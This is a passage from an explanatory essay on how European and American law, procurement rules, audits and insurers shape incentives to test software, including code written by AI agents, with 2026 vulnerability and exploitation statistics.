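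The main duties begin on December 11, 2027, and Brombach still gave December 2027 as the start in September 2026. Products already on the market by then are exempt from them unless the maker substantially modifies the product, but the reporting duties already apply. A company may therefore have a new reason to worry about attacks on an old product without having much reason to test it more.

The ban on *known* exploitable vulnerabilities gives makers a reason not to look for flaws, since a maker that never looks knows of fewer. The testing requirement is supposed to prevent this, but it is harder to enforce than a reporting deadline. A regulator can easily establish that a report arrived late, but deciding whether a company's tests were "effective" takes expert judgment, usually after something has gone wrong.

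A maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This requirement could help maintainers who receive more reports of flaws than they can fix.

### Paying for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive works through lawsuits instead of inspections. Consumers have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new version into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that in Germany, makers will be liable from that day for apps, other software and AI systems, and consumers will be able to claim for lost data.

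The liability is strict, so the injured person has to show a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. *Agents IA* contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves the customer to bear an AI agent's losses.

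The limit on lost money matters a great deal for ordinary software. The directive would not make the shop described earlier pay for any of its three possible bugs. A negative price costs only the shop, an overcharge of two dollars is purely a loss of money, and a leak of card numbers does not destroy or corrupt the customers' data, though data protection law already covers it. The directive would apply if a photo app erased a customer's family pictures, or if faulty heater software started a fire. It protects only individuals, so a business customer that loses a day's sales depends on its contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the vendor has to pay.

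The directive gives companies a reason to keep records of their checks, though it doesn't specify any. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect when the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so a company that ignored the Cyber Resilience Act could find it harder to defend a lawsuit.

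Records can also hurt a company. A list of 3,600 unfixed warnings, like the one that infuriated a Coverity customer, would look bad in court if one of the bugs it flagged had caused an injury. Some companies may respond by fixing more warnings and others by running fewer tools, and it isn't yet clear which will be more common.

The directive has no special rule for AI-written code either. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022 and later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

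### The American reversal

The United States tried to use the government's buying power to make software more secure. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it, including federal agencies. The White House responded in 2021 with an order on software security, and in 2022 its budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers had attested that they followed secure development practices.

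The government's form, published in 2024, came closer than the European laws to specifying a check. A senior representative of the maker had to sign a statement that the company used automated tools, or something comparable, to look for security vulnerabilities before each release. The form had no question about whether a person or an AI had written the code.

In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the requirement, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency can still choose to ask for the form. Companies that mislead an agency about security can still be liable for fraud. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming its software met security standards.

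### Buyers and insurers

Private buyers can set stricter conditions than the law. A bank buying accounting software will typically send the vendor a long security questionnaire, in which it may ask whether the vendor scans its code, requires a second person to approve changes and hires outsiders to attack its product. To answer fewer of these questionnaires, a vendor can pay an auditor for a SOC 2 report, which describes the company's controls and whether it followed them. To test a rule that somebody must approve every change, the auditor might pick 25 changes and look for a recorded approval, but this doesn't show whether the approver read the code.

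The card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, requires any business that handles card numbers to review its custom code for vulnerabilities before release. An automated tool can do the review. If a person does it, that person cannot be the code's author, and management has to approve the result. This raises the question of whether a developer who asked an agent for the code counts as its author or as an independent reviewer, which the standard's drafters probably did not consider. Many small shops avoid most of these requirements by letting a payment company handle the card numbers, which is probably safer than writing and checking their own code.

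Insurers have mostly asked companies how they protect their systems and seldom how they test their code. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it required multi-factor authentication for logins, but it used it only for its firewall. It agreed to the cancellation. A company that misstated how it tests its code would run a similar risk.

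Of the groups discussed here, only insurers have begun to treat AI differently. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other policies, including those that cover mistakes in professional work.

An insurance exclusion for AI-written code can give a company much more reason to check that code. If a defect leads to a $500,000 claim and the policy pays everything above the first $25,000, the company bears 5% of the loss. If the insurer excludes the claim because an agent wrote the code, the company bears all of it, and the same check becomes worth 20 times as much. But an exclusion for any use of AI applies equally to careful and careless companies. A company could respond by checking more, buying other insurance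 or saying less about its use of AI. A lower premium for companies that test their agents' code would reward checking directly, but the insurer would need a cheap way to confirm the testing.

### A record year for published flaws

Most of this pressure concerns security. Published security flaws normally receive a public identifier called a CVE number. According to VulnCheck figures reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), more than 100,000 flaws were published between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The increase was fastest in the fall. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 in the first eight months, or about 1,650 a week. VulnCheck counted 93,450 by November 9, which implies about 3,500 a week after August if the two counts are comparable.

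The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and it is about the same for those found with AI. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, or 1.3%. VulnCheck later found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 vulnerabilities that Anthropic was credited with finding.

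If the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, twice as many flaws are exploited. Google found that exploitations had grown by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). VulnCheck's data are more reassuring, as the number of flaws newly exploited in the first weeks after publication held steady at about 200 per half-year.

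The percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit is unreliable. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without making software any worse, and Zero Day Clock does not calculate the percentage for this reason. Recent flaws have also had less time to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, the median time between an exploited flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025.

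Some attacks come much sooner. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five flaws in the software within 24 hours of VulnCheck publishing a batch of them on November 8, 2026. VulnCheck had set up decoy copies of OpenEMR in seven countries, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days.

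Managers could draw opposite conclusions from these figures. One who sees the total double may pay for more testing, while another may notice that attackers ignore about 99 flaws in 100 and conclude that most are not worth finding. The second manager has a point about flaws in software the company buys. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws, and it recommends fixing flaws according to how likely attackers are to use them and how much damage they could do. But a company can't rank flaws in its own code this way until it has found them.

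The surge may even reduce checking for a while, because developers who spend the week installing other companies' fixes have less time to test their own code. The Cyber Resilience Act, however, gives makers a reason to check more. Its urgent deadlines apply only to flaws that attackers are exploiting, which makes the few most harmful flaws more expensive for the maker.

### The case against mandates

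Compliance costs, like the cost of setting up a check, burden small companies most. If the risk assessment, documentation and outside advice cost $30,000, a five-person firm that makes 1,000 changes pays $30 a change, which is as much as the check saves it in the invented example.

The act's concessions to small firms are modest. Micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and authorities must consider a company's size when they set other fines. However, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher, so even a firm with €2 million in turnover faces a maximum of €15 million. Regulators are unlikely to fine such a firm that much, but the risk might lead a cautious founder not to sell in Europe. The rules are more lenient for open source. The act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible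 for, and authorities cannot fine the foundations that support such projects.

Rules can also produce paperwork without improving software, which was the budget office's complaint about the American form. Signing a form is easy if nobody checks the claims in it. Agents make this worse because they can write a plausible risk assessment in minutes, whereas such a document used to show at least that somebody had spent time thinking about the product. Test results that an outsider can reproduce would be better evidence, and agents make those easier to produce too.

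The last objection is that a rule can stay in place after the advice behind it has changed. In 2003, the US standards agency NIST recommended that people change their passwords regularly. By 2017, it had concluded that this led people to choose weaker passwords, and it advised against it. The card companies' standard still lists changing the password every 90 days as one way to protect accounts that rely on a password alone.

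Testing standards can adapt, but slowly. DO-178C came out nineteen years after the previous version, with a supplement that lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this problem by not naming a testing method, but that leaves manufacturers unsure how much testing is enough. Technical standards are meant to clarify this, and a manufacturer that follows an officially recognized one is presumed to comply with the parts of the act the standard covers. If such a standard named fuzzing, many companies that have never run a fuzzer would probably start, but they would have little reason to switch when a better method became available.
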